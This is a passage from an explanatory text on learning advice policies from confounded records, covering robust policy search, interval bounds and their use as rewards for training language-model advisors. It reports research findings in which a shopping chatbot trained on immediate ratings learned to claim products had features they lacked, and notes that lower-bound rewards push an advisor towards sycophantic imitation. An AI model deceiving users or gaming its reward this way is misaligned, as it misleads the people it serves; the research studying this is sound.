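The minimax regret share does not account for this learning, and an uneven split is less informative than an even one. The earlier trial of disputed cases needed about 1,900 people to detect a 6-point effect. With 77.5% assigned to Advisor 1, it would need about 2,800. A trial with an even split would finish sooner, but the largest possible regret while it lasted would rise from 11.6 to 25.8 points per person. The higher regret may be worthwhile if the company expects to advise many more people afterwards.

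## How is a policy learned from confounded records?

A company can also use its records to build a new advisor, by searching a policy class (a set of possible rules) for the policy with the best estimated results. This is riskier than comparing two existing advisors, because hidden factors often inflate the estimate most for the policy that looks best.

Suppose the company divides the 100 disputed cases by age.

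| Age | Had surgery | Of these, satisfied | Kept glasses | Of these, satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 35 | 28 (80%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Older | 25 | 17 (68%) | 25 | 14 (56%) |

In the records, surgery appears better by 40 percentage points for younger people and 12 points for older people. A search that ignores hidden factors would recommend surgery to everyone, although a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the 12-point difference among older people.

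### Searching for a guaranteed improvement

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, developed a search that allows for hidden factors. It starts from a baseline policy, such as the current standard of care, and looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over it. Let π(x) be the probability that a policy gives surgery to someone with recorded context x, and π₀(x) the same probability under the baseline. The true improvement is

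E[(π(X) − π₀(X)) · (Y(1) − Y(0))].

The method estimates this by inverse propensity weighting, with Λ limiting the weights as before. If e is a person's propensity for the action they took, the ordinary weight is 1/e and the right weight W lies in the range

1 + (1/e − 1)/Λ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Λ(1/e − 1).

The younger surgery patients have a propensity of 70% and an ordinary weight of 1.43. With Λ = 2, their weights could be anything from 1.21 to 1.86. The uncertainty set contains every combination of weights within these ranges.

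For any given weights, the estimated improvement is the sum, over actions, of the weighted average of (π − π₀) · Y among the people who took that action. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the two policies give the action each person took.

1. Estimate everyone's propensity and work out the range for their weight.
2. For the current policy, find the weights that make its improvement over the baseline as small as possible. These are easy to find, because the people whose outcomes count most in the policy's favour get their lightest weight and the rest get their heaviest. Only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown.
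3. Hold those weights fixed and change the policy slightly in the direction that raises the improvement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, from several starting points, and keep the policy with the largest worst-case improvement. If no policy has one above zero, keep the baseline.

Kallus and Zhou measure outcomes as losses, so they describe this as minimising the worst-case regret against the baseline. The search can stop at a policy that is not the best in its class. For short decision trees, they also give a slower method that finds the best tree.

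### What the guarantee depends on

If the baseline is in the policy class, the search can always fall back on it, so the worst-case improvement it finds, G, is never negative. Kallus and Zhou prove that with two actions and n records, the true improvement is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no smaller than

G − [(BK + 3)/ν] · √(2 log(20/δ)/n).

B is the largest possible size of an outcome, K grows with the flexibility of the policy class, and ν is the smallest probability of either action for anyone, even given their hidden factors. The subtracted term shrinks as the number of records grows, however strong the hidden factors are. So with enough data, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline.

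The subtracted term can shrink slowly as the number of records grows. With a yes-or-no outcome, ν = 25% and δ = 5%, it is at least 131 percentage points for 1,000 records, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. For a million records, it is at least 4 points.

The guarantee also fails if the true Λ is larger than the analyst assumed. It requires both actions to be possible for everyone, and errors in the estimated propensities weaken it. It applies only to the average outcome, so a policy that does no harm on average can still make some people worse off.

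For an advisor, the theorem also covers only the value of following the advice, not the value of giving it.

### Why a large Λ leads back to the baseline

If the class contains every possible policy, the best choice for each kind of person depends only on the interval for their own treatment effect. Jin and colleagues prove that the search should change the baseline's decision only where that interval excludes zero. The example results below use the sharp bounds described earlier, with glasses for everyone as the baseline.

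| Λ | Effect of surgery, younger (points) | Effect of surgery, older (points) | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +12 | Surgery for everyone |
| 1.5 | +23 to +51 | −3 to +27 | Surgery for younger people only |
| 2 | +13 to +57 | −15 to +34 | Surgery for younger people only |
| 4 | −10 to +66 | −30 to +45 | Glasses for everyone |

The tipping points are at a Λ of about 1.4 for older people and 3 for younger people. Above 3, the learned policy is the baseline, which is always the result for an ordinary log when Λ has no limit.

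Like the rule of keeping the incumbent, the search favours the baseline policy. If the baseline were surgery for everyone, the learned policy would also be surgery for everyone in every row.

One way to weaken this pull towards the baseline is to assume that hidden factors strongly affect only some people. Kallus and Zhou offer a version with a budget that limits how far the weights can differ from the ordinary ones on average, so a few people can have extreme weights but not everyone. The budget makes the search less conservative, but the analyst has to choose its size as well as Λ.

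### A test on hormone therapy data

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, the hormone therapy study described earlier. They learned policies from the records of 48,458 women in the observational part and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody.

The outcome was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better, minus an invented bonus for women who had the therapy. The bonus stood for benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms, and the researchers varied it from 0.5 to 1.5 points of blood pressure. With a bonus of 0.93, the policies from two standard methods that assume no hidden factors did worse than treating nobody. The new method's results depended on Λ.

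| Λ | Result compared with treating nobody (points of blood pressure) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.24 worse |
| 1.11 | 0.25 worse |
| 1.15 | 0.21 better |
| 1.20 | 0.47 better |
| 1.25 | 0.13 better |
| 1.35 | 0.08 worse |
| 7.39 | No difference |

The method helped here, but only for a narrow range of Λ, and the pattern changed with the bonus. With a bonus of 1.43, the learned policy was 0.22 points better than treating nobody at Λ = 1.11 but 0.51 points worse at Λ = 1.28. More caution did not always reduce harm, perhaps because of chance or because the women in the trial differed from those in the observational part.

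These differences are small, and the table of results gives no margins of error. The trial groups were also slightly unequal, with 50.2% of the women having the therapy. Kallus and Zhou's estimate doubles each woman's outcome without correcting for this imbalance, which they consider negligible. With blood pressures above 100, the imbalance alone could make a policy of treating everyone look almost a point worse than it is.

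One suggested way to choose Λ without a trial is to learn a policy at each of several values and calculate its worst-case result at all the others. In the hormone data, a policy learned with Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy learned with Λ = 1.14 was safe up to about 1.2 and lost little benefit if there was less confounding. For most of the recorded factors, leaving one out changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but leaving out age changed them more.

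### Sharper bounds and simpler rules

The original method is more cautious than its assumption requires because, as in the earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, it does not make the weights add up correctly within each recorded context. With Λ = 2, giving surgery only to younger people guarantees an improvement of 6.5 points across the 100 disputed cases, but Kallus and Zhou's calculation allows a loss of 9.5 points. In its worst case, older people get 61% of the total weight among surgery patients and only 41% among those who kept their glasses, although they are half of the 100 people. The method would therefore keep everyone on glasses.

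Jin and colleagues use the sharp bounds instead. Let τ⁻(X) and τ⁺(X) be the lower and upper ends of the interval for the treatment effect in context X. The worst-case improvement of a policy over the baseline is

E[τ⁻(X) · max(π(X) − π₀(X), 0) − τ⁺(X) · max(π₀(X) − π(X), 0)].

Each person newly given the treatment adds the lower end of their interval, and each person who loses it subtracts the upper end.

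This formula also works when the policy class is restricted, for example to short decision trees that a doctor can check. The search then adds up the interval ends over everyone a rule would affect. Suppose the company cannot use age and must treat all disputed cases alike. With Λ = 1.5, surgery for all guarantees at least 23 points for younger people and −3 for older people, or about +10 on average, so the learned policy is surgery for everyone, even though the interval for older people includes zero. With Λ = 2, the average falls to −1 and the learned policy goes back to glasses.

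The ends of the interval have to be estimated from the log. Jin and colleagues give each person a doubly robust score, and the average of these scores equals the worst-case improvement. Small errors in the estimated propensities and outcome distributions are roughly multiplied together, so two errors of 10% leave one of about 1%. With 10,000 records, Kallus and Zhou's method needs propensities accurate to around 1%, which usually means knowing the right formula for them. The doubly robust scores need both estimates to be accurate only to about 10%, which flexible machine learning methods can often achieve. The theory assumes a continuous outcome, such as earnings.

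In a simulation with a true Λ of about 4.5, a policy that ignored hidden factors treated 95% of people. Policies chosen to maximize the worst-case improvement had the best average results when the analyst set Λ to about 2.7, well below the true value. The worst case had not occurred, so guarding fully against it made average results worse. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops another sharp estimator, which also did better than Kallus and Zhou's in simulations as confounding grew.

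### Job training and preschool

Jin and colleagues applied their method to 9,223 applicants in the US job training study mentioned earlier, subtracting a cost of $1,216 from the earnings of each person trained. The rules could use only one cutoff for education and one for previous earnings. The researchers tried two goals, corresponding to maximin on improvements and maximin on values.

| Λ | Largest worst-case improvement over no training | Largest worst-case earnings |
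|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train almost everyone | Train people with more than 7.5 years of education and earnings below $40,800, which is almost everyone |
| 2 | Train almost nobody | Train people with at least 10.5 years of education and earnings below $35,144 |
| 2.5 | Train almost nobody | Train about 5% |

The researchers used the random assignment of eligibility as a benchmark and arrived at Λ = 2.5 for the first goal and 4.5 for the second. At those values, both policies select hardly anyone for training. A minimax regret policy based on the same random assignment selects about 96% of applicants.

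Jin and colleagues object that such a policy is no use for targeting. But if training helps nearly everyone, a selective policy would be wrong. The records and the instrument are not enough to tell whether it does, so the choice of rule largely determines whether 5% or 96% of applicants get training.

Their other application concerns Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from low-income families. Of 3,826 children, 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 went to another preschool and 1,051 went to none. The outcome was the score on a vocabulary test. A policy that ignored hidden factors sent no children to Head Start. Leaving out family income changed the odds of attendance by a factor of up to 3.6 for 95% of children, so the researchers used Λ = 3.6. The new policy sent a disadvantaged group to Head Start and recommended no preschool for most other children. It stayed much the same for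 Λ from 1.5 to 4.

The researchers point out that this fits the programme's mission, but that is weak evidence that the policy is right. An option's worst-case value falls furthest where few people chose it, so choosing the option with the highest worst-case value (maximin) tends to favour whatever a group was already doing. No trial has checked whether the children would do better under the policy.

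A policy can also let some people decide for themselves. Jin and colleagues add this as a third option, and its value is known because the log already records how people fare when they choose. In the disputed cases, 34 of the 50 younger people and 31 of the 50 older people are satisfied now. With Λ = 2, surgery for all would satisfy at least 37 of the younger people. Among the older people, surgery for all might satisfy only 26, and glasses for all might satisfy only 21. The policy would therefore give surgery to the younger group and let the older group choose. The third option suits an advisor, which can decline to recommend anything when the evidence does not justify overriding what people know about themselves.

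### Learning as weighted classification

Choosing between two treatments for each person is like sorting emails into spam and not spam, except that some mistakes matter more than others. Hruza and colleagues recount how Pu and Zhang (2021) used this similarity to learn policies from instruments. An instrument gives an interval for the treatment effect in each kind of person. The interval determines which treatment has the smaller possible loss, and the difference between the two possible losses determines how much a mistake matters.

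The same calculation works for intervals from any source. For older people with Λ = 1.5, surgery could be up to 3 points worse than glasses or up to 27 points better. The better label is therefore "surgery", and choosing "glasses" instead adds about 23 points to the largest possible loss. Someone whose interval ran from −14 to +15 would get the same label, but with a weight of only 1. When a simple rule cannot give everyone their better label, it gives the other label to people with small weights first.

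This is minimax regret without splitting, so it is less cautious than searching for a guaranteed improvement over glasses, which would leave older people with their glasses. Minimizing the weighted count of mistakes directly is hard because the count jumps whenever a person's label changes. Pu and Zhang replaced the count with a smooth penalty and used a support vector machine, a standard classification method.

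Hruza and colleagues extend this to more than two actions. The largest possible loss from an action is the highest upper bound among the alternatives minus the action's own lower bound. If an action's value is at least 6 and no alternative can exceed 8, choosing it loses at most 2. The method places the actions at equal angles from one another, so three actions form the corners of an equilateral triangle. It learns a function that turns each person's context into a direction, then recommends the action at the nearest corner. Separate yes-or-no classifiers for each action would not compare the actions with one another, and they might all answer yes or all answer no.

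The intervals can come from linear programming. For each kind of person, the unknowns are the shares who would respond in each possible way to the instrument and the treatment. These shares cannot be negative, must add up to one and must reproduce the frequencies in the log. Linear programming finds the smallest and largest average outcomes that meet these constraints. Hruza and colleagues use software that does this for many combinations of instruments, treatments and outcomes. In their simulations with hidden confounding, the learned rules came closer to the best possible rule than existing alternatives. However, the quality of any learned rule depends on how narrow the intervals are.

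### Advice given in a series

Many decisions come in series. A patient might consult an advisor at every check-up, and each answer depends on what happened after the last one. To estimate the value of following the advice throughout, an analyst multiplies the weights from all the decisions. If hidden factors can make each weight wrong by a factor of up to Λ, the product of T weights can be wrong by a factor of up to Λ^T. With Λ = 1.5, that factor is 7.6 after five decisions and 58 after ten.

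*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this happens. Suppose half of all patients will end up satisfied and half will not, whatever they do. At each check-up, patients choose between treatments A and B. The odds of choosing A are 1.5 for the patients who will be satisfied and 1/1.5 for the others. The standard estimates for a log of any size are then as follows.

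| Decisions | Ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied among those who always chose A | Estimated satisfaction, always A | Estimated satisfaction, always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 58 | 98% | 2% |

The correct figure is 50% in every case, but a policy search would always choose A because of a hidden factor that moves each choice only from 50% to 60%.

Dropping the limit on hidden factors does not help either. If 70% of people follow the advice at each decision, whatever they did before, 17% follow all of it over five decisions and 3% over ten. The worst-case interval for following the whole series would be 83 percentage points wide for five decisions and 97 for ten.

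### Confounding at one decision

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision in a series, and that the analyst knows which one. The total error then stays within the limit for a single decision, however long the series is. The assumption might be reasonable when an expert makes the first decision using unrecorded information and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

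The bounds use Rosenbaum's limit Γ, the most by which the odds of treatment can differ, as a ratio, between any two similar people. A simple lower bound divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ, but this is far too cautious, because some of the unseen outcomes have to balance others. The improved bound requires these adjustment factors to average one. An analyst can compute it by fitting a prediction model that penalises errors in one direction Γ times as much as errors in the other.

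One test of the bounds used simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient's treatment involved up to five decisions about antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and hidden illnesses affected only that first decision. With a true Γ of 2, the standard estimates exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. The improved bounds still correctly showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better, but the simple bounds could not. With a true Γ of 5, the conclusion held up to Γ = 5.6 under the improved bounds but only up to 1.75 under the simple ones.

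The other test simulated autistic children who speak very little. One policy began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who progressed slowly. The other used the device from the start. The first decision was random, but therapists made the second using unrecorded impressions. In one version, the policy that began with therapy was worse, but standard methods still rated it higher. With Γ = 2, the improved bounds showed that hidden factors could explain its apparent advantage. In another version, the policy that began with therapy was better, and the bounds confirmed this for Γ up to 4.2.

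The paper contrasts these results with confounding at every decision, which it says can badly bias the estimates even in small amounts. The example with treatments A and B proves that this can happen, but the paper includes no experiment with confounding at every decision. Both medical tests used simulated patients and confounded a single decision, so they do not measure how much worse the problem gets in realistic care. The example is also extreme, because the same hidden factor pushes every choice in the same direction and completely determines the outcome. The effects of factors that change between visits could partly cancel out.

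### Which assumptions make long series manageable?

For sepsis, the one-decision assumption holds only if staff ignore anything unrecorded after the first hour or so, and we cannot check this from the log. The assumption is harder to believe when patients choose for themselves, because a trait such as being easygoing can affect their decision at every check-up.

An organisation that controls the treatment can make the assumption true by randomising every decision except one. Randomising only the advice would provide an instrument at each step, but the share of people who follow the advice every time shrinks as the number of steps grows.

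Another option is to limit the effect of hidden factors on outcomes instead of choices. Namkoong and colleagues mention earlier research on HIV therapy that modelled how much confounding at each step could bias the outcome. These biases add up instead of multiplying, so if confounding at each of ten decisions could bias average satisfaction by at most 2 points, the total bias would be at most 20 points. That is still large, but it grows much more slowly with the number of decisions than a bound that is multiplied by 1.5 at each one.

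An analyst could also treat the whole series as one choice and apply a single Λ to it. This keeps the bounds narrow only if the total effect of hidden factors is small. A total limit of 1.5 over ten decisions allows a factor of only 1.04 at each decision if the effects all run in the same direction. Few people would believe that hidden factors matter so little.

There is not yet a good method for records in which more than one decision, but not every decision, is confounded. Namkoong and colleagues consider a handful of confounded decisions, say two to five, a natural next case. But the worst case then involves products of unknown adjustments, so their method for finding it no longer works. Data also become scarce over long series of decisions. In the simulations, so few patients followed a given policy beyond about ten decisions that estimation became difficult regardless of hidden factors.

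## Can an interval serve as a reward for training an advisor?

An interval can serve as a reward if it rests on a believable limit on how much hidden factors affect who follows the advice. Without such a limit, using the lower bound as the reward trains an advisor to repeat what people already do, and using the upper bound trains it to contradict them.

Most training methods need one number for each piece of advice. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the training software adjusts the model slightly in the direction that raises the average reward, called the gradient. A company comparing two advisors uses an interval once, but training uses it for many thousands of adjustments, so a bias in the reward can affect everything the advisor recommends.

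The calculations about incentives below are original derivations from the bounds described earlier. No experiment has confirmed that real models respond as they predict.

### What the ends of the interval teach

Suppose that 100 people have the same recorded context. Eighty keep their glasses, and 48 of them (60%) are satisfied. The other 20 have surgery, and 18 of them (90%) are satisfied. With no limit on hidden factors, recommending glasses to everyone has a value of at least 48%, because the worst case counts all 20 surgery patients as dissatisfied with glasses. Recommending surgery to everyone has a value of at least 18%. An advisor trained on the lower bound would recommend glasses. It would recommend glasses even if all 20 surgery patients were satisfied, since the lower bound for surgery would be only 20%.

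Let π(a | X) be the probability that the advisor recommends action a in context X. The average lower bound is

E[π(D | X) · Y].

A record adds to this reward only if the advisor recommends what the person did and the person was satisfied. Each satisfied person's record therefore pushes the advisor towards that person's choice, and the records of dissatisfied people have no effect. In the example, 48 records push the advisor towards glasses and 18 towards surgery.

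The lower bound cannot exceed the current satisfaction rate, which is 66% here. An advisor reaches that maximum by predicting what each person was going to do anyway and recommending it, which helps nobody. A language model might come close, because people often reveal what they want in the way they ask. It would recommend surgery to someone who complains about their glasses and advise against it to someone who mentions a fear of operations. This would look like sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

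The average upper bound is

1 − E[π(D | X) · (1 − Y)].

If the reward is the upper bound, only the records of dissatisfied people matter, and each one makes the advisor less likely to recommend what that person did. Advice that nobody followed cannot lose any reward. The upper bound is 68% for glasses and 98% for surgery, and surgery's would still be higher, at 80%, if none of the 20 surgery patients had been satisfied. Rewarding an upper bound can make sense for a system that chooses the action itself, because a bad action soon produces bad results and its upper bound falls. But if people keep ignoring an advisor's strange suggestions, the upper bounds for those suggestions stay high.

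A limit on hidden factors changes the incentives.

| Λ | Satisfied if all keep glasses | Satisfied if all have surgery | Surgery's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56% to 63% | 86% to 93% | +23 to +37 |
| 4 | 51% to 66% | 66% to 96% | 0 to +45 |
| 6 | 50% to 67% | 50% to 97% | −17 to +47 |
| No limit | 48% to 68% | 18% to 98% | −50 to +50 |

With Λ = 1.5, surgery has the higher lower bound, 86 to 56. Surgery remains better in every possible world until Λ reaches 4, and its lower bound remains higher until Λ reaches 6. So the lower bound is a sensible reward at moderate values of Λ and comes to reward imitation only as Λ grows.

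With a limit of Λ = 4, the treatments tie if 34 of the 100 people would be dissatisfied with either one. Only 2 of those 34 had surgery, so their odds of having it are a quarter of the overall odds. Screening could easily lower the odds that much, because surgeons turn away people whose eyes are unsuitable. If it did, a company that assumed Λ = 1.5 would be training its advisor to send unsuitable people for surgery.

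### Midpoints, filters and weights

When everyone must get the same advice, choosing the action whose interval has the highest midpoint gives the smallest possible regret. Used as a reward, the midpoint pushes the advisor towards what satisfied people did and, equally strongly, away from what dissatisfied people did. With no limit on hidden factors, it ranks actions by the number of satisfied people minus the number of dissatisfied people. This difference is 48 − 32 = 16 for glasses and 18 − 2 = 16 for surgery, so both have a midpoint of 58% and training doesn't favor either one.

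Popularity still affects the midpoint. If 90 people instead of 80 had kept their glasses, with the same satisfaction rates, the net counts would be 18 for glasses and 8 for surgery. In the original example, any finite Λ breaks the tie in favour of surgery, but only slightly when Λ is large.

The three rewards also use different amounts of data from the log of 1,000 decisions. The lower bound uses records from the 720 satisfied people, the upper bound from the other 280, and the midpoint from everyone.

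A more cautious company could train only on comparisons whose interval excludes zero. This would suit direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The company would create a pair such as "surgery over glasses" for a given context only if surgery was better in every world that Λ allows.

With no limit on hidden factors, an ordinary log would yield no pairs. Suppose the records of the 1,000 people differ only in whether Advisor 1 recommended surgery or glasses, which gives two groups of 500. The tipping points are 2 for the first group and 1.6 for the second. All 1,000 records are kept at Λ = 1.5, half at Λ = 1.8, and none at Λ = 2 or above. A small change in an assumption that nobody can check could therefore remove the whole training set.

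The surviving pairs can also lead a model to give unsupported advice in the cases that the filter removed. In the earlier split of the disputed cases by age, only the interval for younger people excludes zero at Λ = 1.5, and it favours surgery. Surgery is therefore the better answer in all of those pairs, and a model trained only on them might recommend it to older people too. The company could prevent this by adding examples for older people in which the better answer leaves the choice to the person.

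Weighting avoids a sharp cutoff, but the company has to be careful about what it weights. Suppose it multiplies the satisfaction rate among people who took an action by one minus the width of the worst-case interval, as a measure of how much can be learned from the log. That weight equals the share of people who took the action. The result is 60% × 0.8 = 48% for glasses and 90% × 0.2 = 18% for surgery. These are the lower bounds, so this weighting rewards imitation again.

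Giving every possible answer in a context the same weight is safer. The weight then affects how much that context matters when training involves trade-offs between contexts, but not which answer scores best within it. With Λ = 1.5, the interval for surgery's effect is 28 points wide for younger people and 30 for older people, so weights based on width would be almost equal. Nearly all the data would count, including the older people's records, even though those records don't establish which treatment is better. Weights based on the midpoint, as in the classification method described earlier, would give the older people less influence.

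### How researchers have trained language models on outcomes

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on intervals computed from confounded outcomes. Researchers have trained models on outcomes in other ways, usually with a single number as the reward.

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, showed how easily a model learns from a confounder. On the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the results. The original model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers to new questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was 13.7%, close to the one in seven expected from the data. After direct preference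 optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers, it was 21.2%, even though the phrase did nothing to improve an answer.

Logged outcomes can still be useful. Loghmani also used headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. The first model learned from full comparisons, and the second from only one headline per experiment, as if the site had never compared headlines. They scored 0.82 and 0.74 at picking the headline that got more clicks, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second model had only about 26% as much training data, so confounding may explain only part of the gap.

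The same experiment showed a problem with testing on held-out records. Developers often use such records to set the penalty that discourages a model from fitting complicated patterns. A penalty of 18,000 did best on held-out log data, but 50,000 did best on real headline comparisons. Records held out from a confounded log have the same confounding as the rest, so a model can do well on them by learning that confounding.

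Loghmani's proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder contributes to each outcome and subtracts that amount before training. Loghmani tested it on simulated sports headlines, where the true reward was positive sentiment but the recorded outcome also included a tenth of the team's popularity. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for every unit of sentiment. The recorded outcome therefore changed by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 per unit of sentiment, which hid the benefit of positive headlines. Training on the raw outcome left average sentiment at 0.49, close to the original model's 0.45. DeconfoundLM raised it to 0.85, nearly as high as the 0.88 from training on the true reward with some noise. But the method can only subtract the effect of a confounder that was recorded.

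*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyLift, a method for text and other complex actions. PolicyLift also adjusts only for recorded factors. It works in three stages.

1. Sort the logged texts into a few categories that predict the outcome and appear in many contexts.
2. Estimate the outcome of each category in each context, and choose the best category among those the old system produces often enough.
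3. Ask the old system for answers until one falls into the chosen category, and use that answer.

If the chosen category makes up 10% of the old system's answers, the third stage takes ten tries on average. Drawing answers from the old system keeps the old mix within each category, so the category's logged results still apply. A new model could write different answers in the same category that work less well. PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236 on a benchmark of personalised film descriptions with simulated user responses.

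The method assumes that, given the recorded context, the choice of text is unrelated to hidden factors. This is plausible for an advisor's text if the log contains the full prompt, because the text then varies only through the model's own sampling. It is much less plausible for what people do after reading the text. PolicyLift could therefore help train an advisor for the value of giving advice, but confounding would remain if a company treated people's own choices as the actions. The company could replace the estimate for each category with an interval, although Schweisthal and colleagues do not try this.

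Random assignment is the only one of these approaches that deals with unrecorded factors in real outcomes. An early example is causal preference optimisation, which Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, tested on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. It uses experiments in which chance decides who reads which text, and estimates the value of a new model as the average of

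[P_new(text) / P_experiment(text)] × outcome.

If the new model would write a text twice as often as the experiment showed it, that text counts double. A second version adds a model that predicts outcomes, which can be trained on confounded data, and uses the experiment to correct that model's errors. This version is doubly robust, meaning the estimate is right on average if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are correct.

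One test used texts arguing for US support of the Hong Kong democracy protests, and the outcome was how strongly readers then agreed. The estimated average outcome was 26.0 for causal preference optimisation, 24.5 for a model fine-tuned only to imitate the texts, and 22.3 for one trained on predicted outcomes alone. The researchers then reversed every outcome in the data used for the predictions. The model trained on predicted outcomes alone did significantly worse, but the doubly robust version of causal preference optimisation did not. It seemed to improve, and the researchers don't explain why.

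These results are encouraging but modest. GPT-4 judged which texts were more persuasive, and its agreement with human judges was only slightly higher than their low agreement with one another. Reversing every outcome is also an artificial kind of confounding. For an advisor, randomly assigning texts would again determine only the value of giving the advice.

### Simulating the outcome instead

A company could avoid confounded logs by simulating what happens after the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots this way. Each chatbot had a list of products whose features the customer, played by a large language model, could not see. One version of the training used the customer's rating at the end of the conversation. The other showed the customer some of the consequences before the rating, such as whether the television they had bought had the resolution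 they needed.

The researchers scored each purchase by its true usefulness. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When the researchers used customers' immediate ratings as the chatbot's reward, the ratings rose during training while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

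Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. This supports the case for training on outcomes, but it does not show how to learn from a confounded log. The simulator could work out the result of any purchase because it had data on every product's features and the customer's needs. A simulator for the surgery example would need the outcomes that are missing from the log. Simulated customers can also change character in response to what a chatbot says, as in the earlier experiments on simulated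 users.

| Method | Source of outcomes | Protection against unrecorded confounders |
|---|---|---|
| DeconfoundLM | Logs | None |
| PolicyLift | Logs | None |
| Causal preference optimisation | Experiments, with logs as an optional addition | Random assignment of texts |
| RLHS | Simulation | Avoids logged outcomes, but relies on the simulator |

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025) list confounding by user-specific factors among the persistent problems of learning rewards from preferences. They recommend targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data. This approach would be closer to causal preference optimisation than to the two methods that rely on logs.

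### Rewards known only within bounds

A reward model, which predicts the reward for each answer, gives a single score even when the logged data are consistent with a wide range of values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the precision of an estimate from whether the model behind it can recover the causal effect, and more training data improve only the precision.

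*Learning from Interval Targets* (2025) describes a natural strategy for training on labels that are intervals, which is to look for a model whose predictions always lie inside them. But in the example with no limit on hidden factors, a reward model could score glasses at 50% and surgery at 90%, or glasses at 65% and surgery at 20%. Both pairs lie inside the intervals but lead to opposite advice. Which pair the model learns might depend on how training began.

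This strategy can recover the truth if the intervals differ enough. *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets* (2023) assumes that any given wrong value seldom falls in the same interval as the true one, so many examples together can rule it out. Confounded logs violate this assumption because everyone with the same recorded context has the same interval for surgery. Adding more people to the log therefore can't rule out a wrong value inside that interval.

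In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise methods that pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the evidence. They suggest choosing the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. If the task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another, that answer is the midpoint of the range of possible values, and its largest error is half the width of that range.

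Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated road on which a driver passes balls, squares and triangles. The algorithm is given only a few of the driver's preferences and estimates how much the driver prefers one route to another. The evidence was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fitted the evidence could have been off by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. The method also reports the largest possible error, so a developer can see when to collect more feedback instead of training on the estimate. Lazzati and Metelli did not train a language model or use confounded outcomes. A midpoint calculated from a confounded log would still depend on how popular each action was.

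The published method closest to rewarding a lower bound is PROWL, from Ishikawa and Tamano's *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026). It assumes that the recorded reward R may exceed the true reward by at most a known amount U, which they call a certificate. The method learns a treatment rule from the guaranteed reward, max(R − U, 0), and gives a lower bound on the rule's true value that also allows for sampling error.

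Ishikawa and Tamano applied PROWL to a trial that randomized whether doctors received an electronic alert about hospital patients with acute kidney injury. The reward gave 60% of the weight to survival, 25% to avoiding dialysis and 15% to the injury not getting worse. People may disagree about these weights, so the method allowed the survival weight to vary by 10 percentage points and the other two by 5. For example, a patient who died without dialysis and without the injury getting worse had a recorded reward of 0.40 but a guaranteed reward of only 0.30.

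| Rule | Guaranteed value | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.905 | 0% |
| PROWL | 0.904 | 50% |
| PROWL without the certificate | 0.904 | 51% |
| Always alert | 0.900 | 100% |

Never sending an alert did best, although the differences were tiny, and the certificate had little effect here. But in one of the simulations, the recorded reward was too optimistic mainly for one treatment in vulnerable patients, and PROWL chose clearly better rules than methods that ignored this. A certificate that lowers every action's reward by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. If the certificate is too loose, it shrinks the differences between actions, leaving the learner little information for choosing among them. Bounds from a log with a large Λ would have the same weakness.

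PROWL also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. It models uncertainty about how good a recorded result really was, so subtracting a certificate would not account for the unseen outcomes in the surgery log. The company would first have to calculate bounds for each action in each context, then use the lower bounds as rewards.

### When training changes who follows the advice

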